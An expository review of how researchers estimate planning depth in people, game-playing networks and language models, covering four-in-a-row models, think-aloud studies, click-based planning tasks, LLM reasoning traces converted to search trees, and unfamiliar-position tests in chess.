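Giving players extra thinking time can show that they benefit from it, but not how many moves ahead they look. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate that number from people's moves in four-in-a-row. In this game, two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a board with 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to line up four pieces horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins.

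The size of the game affects how well planning depth can be estimated from moves. Chess is so complex that models have struggled to predict the moves of individual players. The two-step task is too simple. *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* points out that it requires thinking only two steps ahead and that its decision tree is small enough to explore completely. Four-in-a-row lets people think further ahead, and a program can still imitate how they play.

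### How the model picks a move

The model of van Opheusden and colleagues scores a position by its visible features. It measures how close each side's pieces are to the centre and counts four patterns, each with a weight: two adjacent pieces with room to become four, two separated pieces on an otherwise empty line of four squares, three pieces on a line of four with the remaining square empty, and a completed four.

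value for Black = centre term + b × (weighted count of Black's patterns) − w × (weighted count of White's patterns) + random noise

When Black is to move, b equals a constant C and w equals 1. The values swap when White is to move, because three in a row is worth more to the player who can complete it immediately.

The model then uses best-first search, which means that at every round it extends the line that currently looks best for both sides. In the researchers' illustration, Black has two candidate moves, which the scoring rule rates at 2.3 and 1.8. The model evaluates White's replies to the first move, and one of them lowers that move's value to 0.3. The model then extends the second move, which now has the higher value. It also prunes, discarding any move that scores too far below the best alternative.

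Three further parts of the model produce human-like mistakes. Before each move, it drops each pattern on the board with a fixed probability for the whole search. After each round of search, it stops with another fixed probability. If that probability is 0.05, it completes about 20 rounds on average. It also occasionally plays a random move. The model has ten adjustable numbers in total.

### From moves to a number

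The researchers fit the model to each person by running it many times in the positions that person faced and adjusting its ten parameters until its moves resemble theirs. In their first experiment, 40 people played each other without time limits and supplied about 137 moves each. The fitted model correctly predicted 40.8 per cent of the moves not used to fit it.

They then run each person's fitted model ten times on each of the same 5,482 positions and measure the length of the best line it finds for both players. The average length, in plies, is that person's planning depth. It depends mostly on the fitted stopping probability (a rank correlation of −0.87). A depth of 5 means that the best line averages five plies in the version of the program that best imitates the person, though nobody has observed the person considering five moves.

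Most people's estimated planning depth was between 4 and 6, which is more than players tend to report and more than earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues give two reasons for caution. Noise builds up along each line, so the model plans later moves only loosely. The model also stops searching at random, so it often continues after its decision has stopped changing. When they gave it a more sensible rule, which ends the search once the choice is unlikely to change, the estimated depths fell. Researchers can't determine from the moves how strict such a rule should be, so the absolute depth is uncertain. However, the team found that depth still increased with expertise across a range of settings.

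A standard check is to fit a model to simulated players with known parameters and see whether the fit recovers them. Kool and colleagues did this for the two-step task, but van Opheusden and colleagues did not run a full recovery study for their four-in-a-row model because it would take too much computation. Fitting the model takes about an hour per person on 20 processor cores. They showed instead that repeated fits to the same data agree and that estimates for the same person are related across sessions. These results show that the measure is reliable, but its estimates of depth could still be consistently too high or too low.

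### What changes with practice

Thirty people played computer opponents in five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, or roughly one ply from first to last, and they overlooked fewer patterns. The weights they gave to the patterns didn't improve. The players moved slightly faster in later sessions, so slower play can't explain the greater depth.

The players gained about 90 Elo points over the five sessions. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, with a loss of about 7 from slightly worse weights. That leaves about 15 points unexplained.

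Depth also rose among 1,000 mobile app users who had played at least 100 games, by nearly one ply between games 1–20 and games 81–100. These users' weights did improve, perhaps because they started out worse than the laboratory players' weights.

In a memory experiment, people who had completed the five sessions were better than newcomers at reconstructing patterns that matter in the game. In one example position, 84 per cent of them correctly replaced a three-in-a-row, compared with 42 per cent of the newcomers. The researchers propose that practised players see these patterns more clearly, can evaluate more positions per second and therefore search deeper. If so, better pattern recognition and deeper search are compatible explanations of skill, which makes it even harder to measure one without the other.

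### Checks against time and gaze

Response times give the depth estimates some support. The researchers fitted the model to people's choices alone, added the stopping rule that ends a search once the decision has settled, and used the size of the resulting search tree to predict how long each move took. Predicted and actual times had an average correlation of 0.35.

They also tracked the eyes of ten players. Where the players looked correlated with the squares the model visited in its search, at 0.54 on average. A heuristic player would look at some of the same squares, since anyone checking for a row of three has to look along the row. A more detailed analysis separated the squares by how far into the model's best sequence of moves they came. Squares up to seven plies ahead still helped predict where people looked, though the nearest ones predicted it best. This is harder to explain if players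 were only checking existing patterns, although the later squares often lie on the same lines of the board as the earlier ones.

Of these checks, only the experiment with time limits was designed to change depth directly. Raising the limit from 5 to 20 seconds per move increased estimated depth by about 0.6 plies, but people played no better. The estimated share of patterns they overlooked also rose by about 4 percentage points, which could explain why play didn't improve. However, both estimates come from the same fit, so the increase in oversights can't independently confirm the increase in depth.

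### Beginners may look only one move ahead

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied people faced with games they had never played. They devised 121 games in which players place pieces on a grid, varying the board size, the number of pieces needed in a row and other rules. In their study of actual play, 302 people played single rounds of 40 of these games and of noughts and crosses, making 9,892 moves.

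Their preferred model, the Intuitive Gamer, looks one step ahead. It scores each possible move by how much it advances the player's goal and obstructs the opponent's, then picks higher-scoring moves more often. The researchers compared it with an Expert Gamer modelled on the four-in-a-row program, which searches to a depth of about five and scores positions with a more elaborate rule.

The one-step model predicted people's moves much better than the Expert Gamer did. By the geometric mean over all moves, it gave the move a person made about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer did, and about twice the probability of a random choice. It was the best of the three models for 37 of the 41 games. Late in a game, versions that searched deeper did about as well, perhaps because fewer moves were left to consider.

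These results seem to conflict with estimates of 4 to 6 plies for people who had played four-in-a-row for less than an hour. A few games of practice may teach people to look further ahead. But the Expert Gamer differs from the Intuitive Gamer in its scoring rule as well as its depth, so we can't attribute its poor predictions to depth alone. Estimates of depth depend on how the modeller assumes people score positions, and the two groups of researchers made different assumptions about this.

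"Depth" can also mean either how far ahead a player searches at each move or how far into the game they imagine play continuing. Before anyone played, Collins and colleagues asked another 238 people to judge how likely each game was to end in a draw or a win for the first player. The best account of their answers was that people imagine about six whole games, with both sides looking one step ahead at each move. A single number for planning depth can't describe such a player well, because they follow consequences to the end of the game but never search more than one step ahead.

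### A deficit that the two-step task missed

Whatever it measures exactly, the four-in-a-row model can detect impairments that a simpler test doesn't. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* compared ten patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, with eight patients who had damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people. The first group played worse, with a median rating of −66 against 34 for the other patients and 28 for the healthy group. (Ratings here are relative, so a negative one has no special meaning.)

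The same study gave a version of the two-step task to 30 patients with damage to this region, 19 with damage elsewhere and 20 healthy people, and found no difference between the groups. The task was unlikely to reveal a difference in model-based choice, because even the healthy participants, whose average age was 62, didn't reliably choose that way. They responded more slowly after a rare transition, so they had noticed which choices usually led where, but they may have had too little reason to use that knowledge.

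The patients overlooked patterns at a higher estimated rate than both comparison groups. Their planning depth was reliably lower than that of the other patients, but not reliably lower than that of the healthy people (p = 0.073). With ten patients, the study can't rule out a real difference in depth from healthy people, but it gives stronger evidence that these patients overlook patterns than that they look less far ahead.

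### Two players, one move

Depth is hard to estimate mainly because a better scoring rule can lead to the same moves as a deeper search. For example, in a row of nine squares numbered from left to right, Black has pieces on squares 4 and 5, White has one on square 2, and the other squares are empty. White's only other piece is in a far corner, and it is Black's turn.

Black should play square 6. That makes three in a row with both ends open, at squares 3 and 7, and White can block only one of them. Two players could find this move in different ways.

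The one-ply player looks only at the position right after her own move. She gives 5 points for each line of four squares that holds three of her pieces and one empty square. The three-ply player considers her move, White's reply and her next move, but her scoring rule is much cruder. It adds 1 point for a completed four of her own, subtracts 1 point for a completed four of White's and ignores everything else.

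| Black plays | Lines with three pieces and a gap | One-ply player's score | What the three-ply player finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 6 | 2 | 10 | a win against any reply: 1 |
| Square 3 | 1 | 5 | White blocks at 6: 0 |
| Square 7 | 1 | 5 | White blocks at 6: 0 |
| Anywhere else | 0 | 0 | no win: 0 |

Both play square 6, so this move doesn't show which of them searched. The four-in-a-row model would also play it without much search, because its patterns count an open three twice.

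In other positions, these two players choose different moves. Suppose White also has three in a row elsewhere, with one end open. The one-ply player still plays square 6 for its 10 points, and White wins on the next move. The three-ply player sees White's win and blocks it. But if the one-ply player's scoring also subtracts 100 points for every unblocked White three, she blocks too, even though she still looks only one ply ahead.

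This can be continued indefinitely. Let V be the three-ply player's scoring rule, and define a new rule W for the position s after Black's move:

W(s) = the minimum over White's replies of the maximum over Black's next moves of V(resulting position)

If a completed four ends the game sooner, V scores the final position instead. A player who looks one ply ahead and scores positions by W will make the same choice as the three-ply player in every position. If the player has to try out the replies to calculate W, it is still searching, but as part of scoring. But a network might have learned to approximate W from examples, in which case it doesn't try out replies when it plays. We can therefore infer depth from moves only if we limit what the scoring rule can recognise.

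Van Opheusden and colleagues limit their model to five features. They acknowledge that people may use others, that growing reliance on those could appear in the model as deeper planning, and that this can't be ruled out in theory. They have some evidence against it. Estimates of depth can be distinguished from the weights of the five included features. Stronger players also had greater estimated planning depth in all 22 alternative versions of the model for which depth could be calculated, including one with an extra three-piece pattern.

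A one-ply player with the same features but no search predicted people's moves less well than the full model. In one of the positions where the two disagree most, the one-ply player favours a losing move, while the full model finds a draw that depends on a forced sequence of ten moves. A simple pattern probably wouldn't reveal such a draw. Positions like this are therefore much better evidence of search than an average over all moves, most of which a good scoring rule could find without search. But the comparison shows only that adding search to these five features improves predictions of people's moves. A richer set of features without search might predict them just as well.

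### Predicting people without a search

The same research group later trained feed-forward networks to predict people's moves, using 90 per cent of 10,874,547 games from the mobile app. Each network took the positions of both sides' pieces as input and gave a probability for every empty square. The networks had no built-in tree, list of patterns or knowledge of what the next position would be.

The largest network correctly predicted 41.7 per cent of moves in games outside its training data. The planning model, fitted to the same training games with one set of parameters for all players, correctly predicted 34.9 per cent. The network gave the moves people made an average probability of 15 per cent, and the planning model gave them 11 per cent (both geometric means).

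The comparison shows that a model without built-in search can predict moves well, even better than the planning model does. The planning model's success in predicting moves is therefore weak evidence that the player searches. But the comparison doesn't show that people play without planning, because the network could have learned to reproduce the results of their planning. It could also have learned any other regularity in some 80 million moves, including a habit of opening in the corners that has no strategic purpose, whereas the planning model has only ten parameters.

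The researchers used the network to look for faults in the planning model, and found that it often failed to stop an opponent who was about to win. The model scored attacking moves elsewhere more highly, so it pruned the defensive move before searching what would follow. Adding a weight for the opponent's immediate threats to the scoring rule improved the model's predictions, closing about a tenth of the gap with the network. This fixed an error about what happens two plies ahead without any deeper search. If the researchers had instead let the original model search longer, they might have fixed some of the same errors and concluded that people plan further ahead.

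The fitting procedure uses only positions and the moves chosen in them, so it must assign the same depth, apart from random error, to any two players who have the same probability of making each move in every position. A network that imitated people perfectly would therefore be assigned a depth of 4 to 6 plies, although it chooses every move in a single pass. This estimate would describe the kind of searcher whose moves the network reproduces. This is Block's objection without the impossible lookup table, because a trained network can come close to perfect imitation.

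### Agents whose depth is known

When a network is combined with a search program, an experimenter can read planning depth from the search tree instead of inferring it from moves. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity*, trained AlphaZero-style programs to play four-in-a-row.

As the agents learned, they planned deeper and judged positions better, and both changes made them stronger, as in earlier work with people. But neither change contributed the most to the agents' strength.

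Greater skill doesn't necessarily mean deeper planning, because a player can become stronger mainly for other reasons. One reason could be a better policy, which in an AlphaZero-style agent guides the search towards promising moves. The human model has no separate policy. It lists every legal move and drops the ones that score badly. If a player improved mainly because good moves came to mind first, the model would have to represent the improvement as better weights, fewer oversights or a deeper search. It is not known how the fitting procedure would divide the improvement among these.

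Strong planning agents can also miss a deep plan. In *Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero*, Lin, Lake and Ma (2024) tested agents whose eight best versions were rated about 90 Elo points above the best human player. The agents failed 45 per cent of 92 puzzles in which the player to move could force a win within five moves, sometimes because they blocked the opponent instead of building threats of their own.

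These agents used tree search, so their failures don't show that they weren't planning. Their network may have directed the search away from the winning line, much as AlphaZero's policy directed it into a wall in the altered mazes. Lin and colleagues found signs of this. A simple classifier could detect three-in-a-row patterns in the network's internal activity but not two-in-a-row patterns, which matter earlier in an attack. When they added scores for two-in-a-row patterns to the network's outputs, accuracy on the puzzles improved by 13 per cent. The agent found more long wins because it had better features, but an observer who saw only the moves could easily have credited the improvement to deeper search.

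The researchers describe a gap between these agents and human-like planning but give no human scores for the puzzles, so people might fail just as many.

### What would validate the method for networks

No published study appears to have fitted the model of human play to a network that plays four-in-a-row without search. Until somebody does, a depth estimate for such a network has no clear meaning. The test would be fairly easy to run, because a network with frozen weights can generate any number of moves from any position, with no fatigue or learning.

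A test of the estimation method should begin with players whose planning depth is known. Zheng and colleagues' agents would be useful here, since their search trees show how deep they actually search. The experimenter would vary only the search budget of one network and check whether the depth estimated from its moves rises with the depth of its search tree. She would also build one-ply players by hand and give them patterns that the human model lacks, such as a penalty for positions where the opponent can make two threats at once. Some of these players should be as strong as the searching agents, so that a difference in skill can't explain the result.

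The method passes the test if it estimates a depth near 1 for the one-ply players and much greater depths for the searching agents, in the right order. It fails if it estimates a depth of 4 or 5 for a strong one-ply player, or if giving an agent a better policy raises its estimated depth while its search tree stays the same. Adding features to the model might fix a failure, but the experimenter would then need to know which features a network uses before measuring its depth.

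Fitting the model to a trained network's policy on its own makes sense only after that. An estimated depth near 1 would mean that a short-sighted rule with five features accounts for the network's moves about as well as a search does. A high estimate could mean either that the network looks ahead across its layers or that it has learned to recognise positions that others have to work out. The network trained on human games makes a good comparison, because if its estimated depth matches that of the people it imitates, the same estimate for another network can't count as evidence of search.

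Choosing the positions carefully could make the test more sensitive. In one of their experiments, van Opheusden and colleagues used a computer to find the positions in which a player's choice would reveal most about the model's settings. For networks, researchers should look for positions in which a deep searcher with simple features and a one-ply player with rich features would choose different moves. Forced sequences of ten moves are good candidates, provided that the network wasn't trained on similar ones.

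## Do spoken thoughts and written reasoning show what decided the move?

When a model fitted to a player's moves estimates that she plans five plies ahead, an obvious check is to ask what she was thinking. Psychologists use methods called process tracing to record the steps before a choice as well as the choice itself. They can ask people to think aloud while deciding, or hide information so that people must uncover each piece before using it. Such a record might distinguish two players who make the same move for different reasons. But a player may leave things out, and even a complete record of what she considered may not show which part decided her move.

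### Thinking aloud at the chessboard

In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, De Groot (1978) describes sessions he ran between 1938 and 1943. He showed chess players, including grandmasters and two world champions, an unfamiliar position from a real game. He asked them to choose a move as though the game were their own and to say what they were thinking as fully as they could. The masters chose better moves, as De Groot expected, but they didn't calculate deeper, as he had also expected them to.

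Half a century before de Groot's study, Alfred Binet sent chess masters a questionnaire about how they kept positions in mind when playing blindfold. Such answers depend on what players remember and on their own theories of how they play. De Groot's players spoke while they were choosing a move, so their reports depended less on either.

*Chess players' thinking revisited* (Gobet, 1998) describes the main result of de Groot's study as finding no difference between skill levels in how deep players searched or how many positions they examined. Holding objected that the study may have been too small to detect a difference, and one of its main comparisons used only five grandmasters and five experts. Charness collected data from weaker players, in which average depth rose by about half a ply for every 200 Elo points. Campitelli and Gobet later used very complex positions and found a strong effect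 of skill on depth. *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011) repeated de Groot's procedure with 22 players and two positions. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the others, but the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions. Depth in spoken reports therefore depends on which players and positions the experimenter picks.

Players may also not mention every move they imagine, because they may imagine moves much faster than they can name them. If a good move simply comes to mind, the player has no steps to report.

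Speaking might also change how a person thinks. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, respond to the critic Smagorinsky, who held that thinking reaches "a new level of articulation" when people put it into speech. They contrast thinking aloud with describing or explaining one's thinking. A chess player who has to explain a move must find reasons for it, and some of them may occur to her only after she has chosen. An experimenter can look for such effects by giving the same positions to players who stay silent and comparing their moves and times with those of players who speak.

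The method is also slow, because researchers have to transcribe and code what people say. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) argue that this labour rules out large samples and is largely why the method declined. They have developed ways to automate both steps.

### Paying to look ahead

Another approach has people do part of their planning on a screen, where their clicks record it. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* introduced a task of this kind, and researchers later used it in four larger experiments. In the first, the participant moves a spider three steps through a web. Sixteen circles each hide a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Before moving, she can click on circles to reveal their values, but each click makes her wait three seconds, and she can click only on circles next to the start or to one she has already revealed. Her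 clicks therefore trace out a search tree. The web has only eight routes, but its circles can be revealed in more than 2.7 billion sequences, so researchers can infer very little about her search from the route alone.

The researchers compared people with a program that clicks in the best possible way, which means maximising the expected value of

points on the chosen route − λ × number of clicks

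where λ is the cost of a click. With a high λ, the program stops as soon as one route looks moderately better than the rest.

Among the 95 people in the first experiment, 81.5 per cent of clicks continued a route that was the best, or equal best, so far, compared with 51.7 per cent expected from random clicking. Continuing the best route so far is best-first search, which the model of human play in four-in-a-row also assumes. But people didn't always search this way. In the second experiment, they tended to compare the first circles of several routes when the large gains and losses lay there, and to click straight down a single route when they lay in the last circles. In the third experiment, people could click anywhere, and they usually looked at the ends of routes first when the largest values lay there. When the values were spread evenly, 92.4 per cent of their clicks followed on from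 a circle they had already revealed, compared with 75.5 per cent for the program. People seem to come to the task already preferring to work forwards.

The clicks show what a person looked at but not whether she used it. In this task, the experimenter can test whether people used what they saw, because the values are random. If people take a route less often when they find −10 instead of 10 in its last circle, that circle influenced the choice.

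The main objection is that participants don't have to do all the planning themselves. The screen shows which circle follows which and keeps the revealed values in view, while a chess player has to work out each position and remember it. The task shows how people decide what to examine when they can buy information about consequences, but not how far ahead they would look unaided.

### Which networks leave a record

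Most game-playing networks leave no comparable record. Researchers need methods for studying a network's inner workings before they can read the numbers inside a policy as a list of moves considered. A search program does keep a tree, but we already know that it plans. Experimenters could train a network on the clicking task, but its clicks would show how it gathers hidden information, not how it picks a move when it can see the whole board.

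Many language models now generate long reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. It resembles a transcript of someone thinking aloud. But a model generates text one word or part of a word at a time, each based on all the text before it, so the reasoning is also input to the answer. An experimenter can therefore edit the reasoning and run the model again, which is not possible with a person's memory of their own thoughts.

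### From written reasoning to search trees

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-in-a-row tournament among 27 language models. Each pair played four games, 1,404 in all. The models received the board as lines of text, with letters for pieces and numbers for runs of empty squares. The researchers chose this game over chess or Go because those are common in training text, so a model might play them from memory.

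The companies that run 13 of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, don't release the full reasoning. The other 14 models produced 9,696 complete reasoning traces over 1,092 games. GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree. If a trace contains a possible move in the centre and two possible replies to it, the tree has one candidate move with two branches below it. The tree includes only moves explicitly considered in the trace.

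To check GPT-5's conversion of traces into trees, a person drew the trees for 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's tree had the same maximum depth as the person's for 98.6 per cent of the traces and was identical for 75 per cent. GPT-5's trees contained 158 moves at a depth of three plies or more and the person's contained 164, so GPT-5 didn't systematically miss deeper moves.

The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.00 to 3.48 plies across the models and a mean of 1.78. Models that wrote larger trees won more often. Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS-120B at medium and high reasoning effort. At high effort it wrote larger trees and won more, which they regard as causal evidence that search improves play. Since both versions have the same weights, the comparison does show that longer reasoning helped. But longer reasoning can also include more careful reading of the board and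 more checks for threats, so, as with the Sokoban network's idle steps, we can't tell from the benefit what the extra computation was doing.

The number of first moves a model considered (its breadth) predicted its win rate. Depth did not reliably improve the prediction once the researchers controlled for breadth (p = 0.82). Depth may still have a modest benefit, because the study had few models and depth and breadth were correlated.

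### Four ways to use a tree

Chen and colleagues then asked how the models used the trees they had written. They compared four rules for turning a tree into a choice. All four score a board s by its visible patterns, as the model of human play does. If h(s) is that score and V(s) is the value a rule gives the board, the rules are:

- **Full tree:** V(s) = h(s) if the tree goes no further. Otherwise V(s) is the highest V among the next boards if the player is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is.
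- **Myopic:** V(s) = h(s) for the board straight after each candidate move. Everything deeper is ignored.
- **Discount:** V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × (the highest or lowest V among the next boards), with γ between 0 and 1. Where the tree ends, V(s) = h(s).
- **No tree:** V(s) = h(s) for the board after every legal move, whether or not the trace mentions it.

Each rule then predicts

chance of a move = e^V(that move) / sum of e^V over all the moves the rule considers

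Suppose a trace covers moves A and B. The board scores 3 after A and 1 after B. The trace also includes a strong reply to A, which lowers the score to −2, and a reply to B, which lowers it to 0. A third legal move, C, scores 3.5 but does not appear in the trace.

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | −2 | 0 | not considered | 12% |
| Myopic | 3 | 1 | not considered | 88% |
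| Discount, γ = 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | not considered | 77% |
| No tree | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 36% |

The researchers fitted the rules to 13 of the language models, leaving out one that had produced too few usable trees. The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13. The myopic rule alone was right on 1,236 turns, and the full-tree rule alone on 512. In the discount rule, the fitted γ was nearly zero for every model, which makes that rule almost identical to the myopic rule. Ignoring the tree altogether gave worse predictions, so it did matter which moves a model had considered, most of all for models that considered only a few.

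Chen and colleagues made two checks that strengthen the result. They simulated players following the full-tree rule and players following the myopic rule, and tested whether the fitting procedure could tell them apart by their moves. It succeeded for 12 of the 13 models, and the exception had the fewest turns. They also replaced the patterns borrowed from human play with a more general set of 15 features. The myopic rule still fitted every model better than the full-tree rule, but γ was now 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for three of them. A γ of 0.44 would cut the chance of A in the example above from 88 to 56 per cent, so it is hard to accept Chen and colleagues' description of that value as small.

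A player that is myopic in this sense can still respond to threats, because the scoring rule counts the opponent's rows of three and so can favour a block without looking ahead to any reply. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often.

The full-tree rule may also be a poor account of how a player would use look-ahead. A move keeps its whole score if the trace mentions no reply to it, but usually loses some of it once the trace mentions a good reply. If a model examines the moves it rates highest most closely, the rule will lower the scores of the moves the model is about to choose. The simulations can't detect this problem, because they include only players that follow one of the two rules. The poor fit is therefore evidence against only one way of using the deeper moves, and a model might use them in another.

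### Deleting part of the reasoning

The researchers' second experiment, which doesn't depend on a scoring rule, used reasoning from three of the models. They had Claude Opus 4.7 label each paragraph with the candidate move it belonged to and the depth of any moves it simulated. They then deleted some paragraphs, gave each of the three models its shortened reasoning back as its own, and had it state a move without reasoning further.

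Deleting only the paragraphs that announced the final decision changed the move on at most 2.1 per cent of turns. The researchers left those paragraphs out of every later condition so that the model couldn't repeat its announcement. They then deleted the whole branch about the chosen move and restored parts of it. For comparison, they did the same with the largest branch about a rejected move. The table gives the percentage of turns on which the move changed for each of the three models.

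| What the researchers did to the branch | Chosen move's branch | Largest rejected branch |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted all of it | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
| Restored paragraphs about the first move only | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.1, 0.0, 1.7 |
| Restored deeper paragraphs as well | 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.7, 0.0, 1.7 |

Deleting the discussion of the chosen move often changed the models' choice, so the written reasoning influenced it. But when only the shallowest paragraphs were restored, the models made their original move on more than 95 per cent of turns, and restoring deeper paragraphs as well made little difference. Written look-ahead is therefore not evidence that look-ahead decided the move. Chen and colleagues give a similar warning to people who monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning.

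Look-ahead could still matter in one way after this experiment. Suppose a model works through a line of four moves and then writes that the first looks strong. That verdict mentions only the first move, so it would be restored with the shallow paragraphs, and it could reflect the deleted calculation. The experiment shows that the model doesn't need the deeper text when it states its move, but that text may still have affected the paragraphs written after it.

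An experimenter could test this by changing the opponent's reply in the look-ahead from a harmless one to a winning one, deleting everything after it, and letting the model continue. A model that uses its look-ahead should abandon its original first move, while one that only writes it out should still recommend that move. As a control, the experimenter would also need to try an equally long edit that substitutes another harmless reply, in case any edit changes the model's recommendation.

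Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might ignore its own look-ahead. It may be unable to carry values back through a long text, or it may have learned to react to obvious threats instead. It may also lose track of the board as it imagines more moves, in which case ignoring the later ones is sensible. MuZero's search had a similar weakness when its learned model was inaccurate. Researchers could examine this third explanation by checking whether the positions described in the traces are correct at each depth.

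A trace without look-ahead would be just as inconclusive, because a language model can also compute something between reading the board and writing its first word, without ever writing it down.

### How far the result reaches

The study covers a single game, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for other tasks. They also advise caution in comparing the models with people. The usual estimate of 4 to 6 plies for people comes from a program fitted to the moves they played, whereas the models' depths come from the moves written in their reasoning. People who thought aloud during four-in-a-row might name far fewer than six plies, and the fitted program might give a language model a greater depth than its written reasoning shows. It would be fairer to convert transcripts of people thinking aloud into trees by the procedure used for the models, or to fit the same program to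 the moves both played.

All 27 models also date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Training that rewards longer and more accurate reasoning could have changed how models use what they write. The experiment requires the full reasoning and a way to feed an edited version back, so it is hard to repeat on models whose owners release only summaries of the reasoning.

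## Do unfamiliar positions separate calculation from recognition?

A player can recognise a position only if she has seen something like it before, but she can calculate in any position using only the rules. Unfamiliar positions played under the same rules should therefore impair recognition more than calculation. This test doesn't require a record of the player's thoughts, and it works on a network with frozen weights.

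Unfamiliar positions separate calculation from recognition only imperfectly. Some heuristics still work in positions nobody has seen, and a planner may judge the positions where its search stops by their resemblance to past cases.

### Memory for real and random positions

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon showed chess positions for five seconds each to a master, a good club player and a beginner, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. When the positions came from the middle of real games, the master replaced about 16 pieces at the first attempt, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, all three replaced only a few, and the master lost his advantage. Chase and Simon concluded that a master remembers a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks.

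Gobet and Simon corrected part of this in 1996, when they pooled the published experiments and found that stronger players remember random positions slightly better. Small familiar groups of pieces turn up by chance even on a scrambled board, and masters know more of them. Scrambling a position therefore weakens recognition but doesn't remove it.

Remembering a position is also different from choosing a move in it. Holding and Reynolds (1982) tested both on partly random positions. Stronger players remembered them no better than weaker players did, but still chose better moves once they had time to study the board. More accurate search is the obvious explanation, but general knowledge, such as what each piece is worth, could also explain the result because it still applies in these positions.

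### A familiar solution that hides a better one

In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) set familiarity against calculation by giving strong chess players a problem with two solutions, a well-known checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. They asked for the shortest win, but many players found the familiar checkmate and missed the shorter one. These players said they were still looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had.

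When the researchers changed a detail of the position so that the familiar checkmate no longer worked, players of similar strength found the shorter one. In a companion paper, the familiar solution reduced experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker, although the strongest players were least affected.

These experts could calculate the three-move win, since players like them did so in the altered position. Recognition had led them to calculate the wrong moves. A player can therefore miss an unfamiliar solution and still be a planner, but only testing the altered position shows this.

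### Networks in positions they have not met

Guez and colleagues count generalisation among the signs of planning. They reasoned that a simple network would struggle to predict the value of every position in a huge space, whereas a planner can search from any position it reaches. They trained their Sokoban networks on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with up to seven. With seven boxes, the larger network's performance fell by 3.5 per cent and the smaller one's by 18.5 per cent. For comparison, they cite a reported loss of 34 per cent for I2A, an earlier agent built to simulate future steps.

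The agent with built-in simulation had the largest loss of the three, so a small loss is not a reliable sign of planning. We also can't infer much about how the larger network chooses from its success. It may have learned a better way to search, or better rules for handling one box at a time, which would apply equally well to a fifth box. The larger network also generalised better from limited training. When both networks trained on only 10,000 levels, the larger network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on old ones, and the smaller network's was 33.5 points lower. The larger network has about 300,000 more weights and does about three times as much computation, so we can't tell which of these helped.

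Chess allows finer control over what is new. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a searchless network of 270 million weights by Ruoss and colleagues' method, but first removed from the training data about 2.5 million positions that can arise only when a pawn is promoted. The network therefore never saw, for example, a side with three queens or with two bishops on squares of the same colour. Its move matched Stockfish's first choice 70.5 per cent of the time on ordinary puzzles and 67.7 per cent of the time on puzzles with the withheld features. It solved 58.8 per cent of the ordinary puzzles completely and 54.7 per cent of the others.

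A third queen moves and attacks exactly as the first two do, so a learned pattern such as "a protected queen beside a trapped king" still fits, and such a small drop need not mean calculation. When Mészáros and colleagues made boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2 per cent of the network's moves were still legal, but only 2 per cent matched Stockfish's first choice and 13.8 per cent were among its top ten. The network had learned how pieces move well enough to play legally on almost any board, but it chose good moves reliably only when new boards resembled familiar ones.

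Fischer random chess shuffles the pieces on each side's back row before the game, which makes memorised openings useless. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, Mészáros and colleagues' network came third of six at ordinary chess and fifth at Fischer random. On Lichess, where it played humans as well as programs, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1,550 and 1,571. The researchers suggest that human opponents also lose their memorised openings, while Stockfish searches in the same way from any starting position. Ruoss and colleagues tested a smaller network, of 9 million weights, against other programs only. Its rating fell from 2,054 at ordinary blitz to 1,539 at Fischer random, which fits that explanation. A rating in unfamiliar positions thus depends on how much the opponents rely on familiarity, so scoring the moves directly is a better test.

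The training data can matter more than whether a position is new. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained small language models of 25 million weights to name the best chess move and tested them on 600 positions with a forced checkmate in one to three moves. A model trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions, none of them in the test, found the right move in 81.7 per cent. Stockfish at its weakest setting, which still searches, found it in 79.3 per cent. A model of the same design trained on 54,681 positions from Stockfish's games against itself found it in only 2.2 per cent.

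Tang attributes the first model's success to pattern-matching, but he didn't examine its inner workings, so this is an interpretation. The comparison between the two models is also uneven, because the second was trained on less than half a per cent as many positions and only 28.3 per cent of its moves were legal. Still, a new puzzle can contain a checkmating pattern that appears thousands of times in training, so checking that no test position occurs in the training set doesn't guarantee that the test is unfamiliar.

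### Language models on scattered boards

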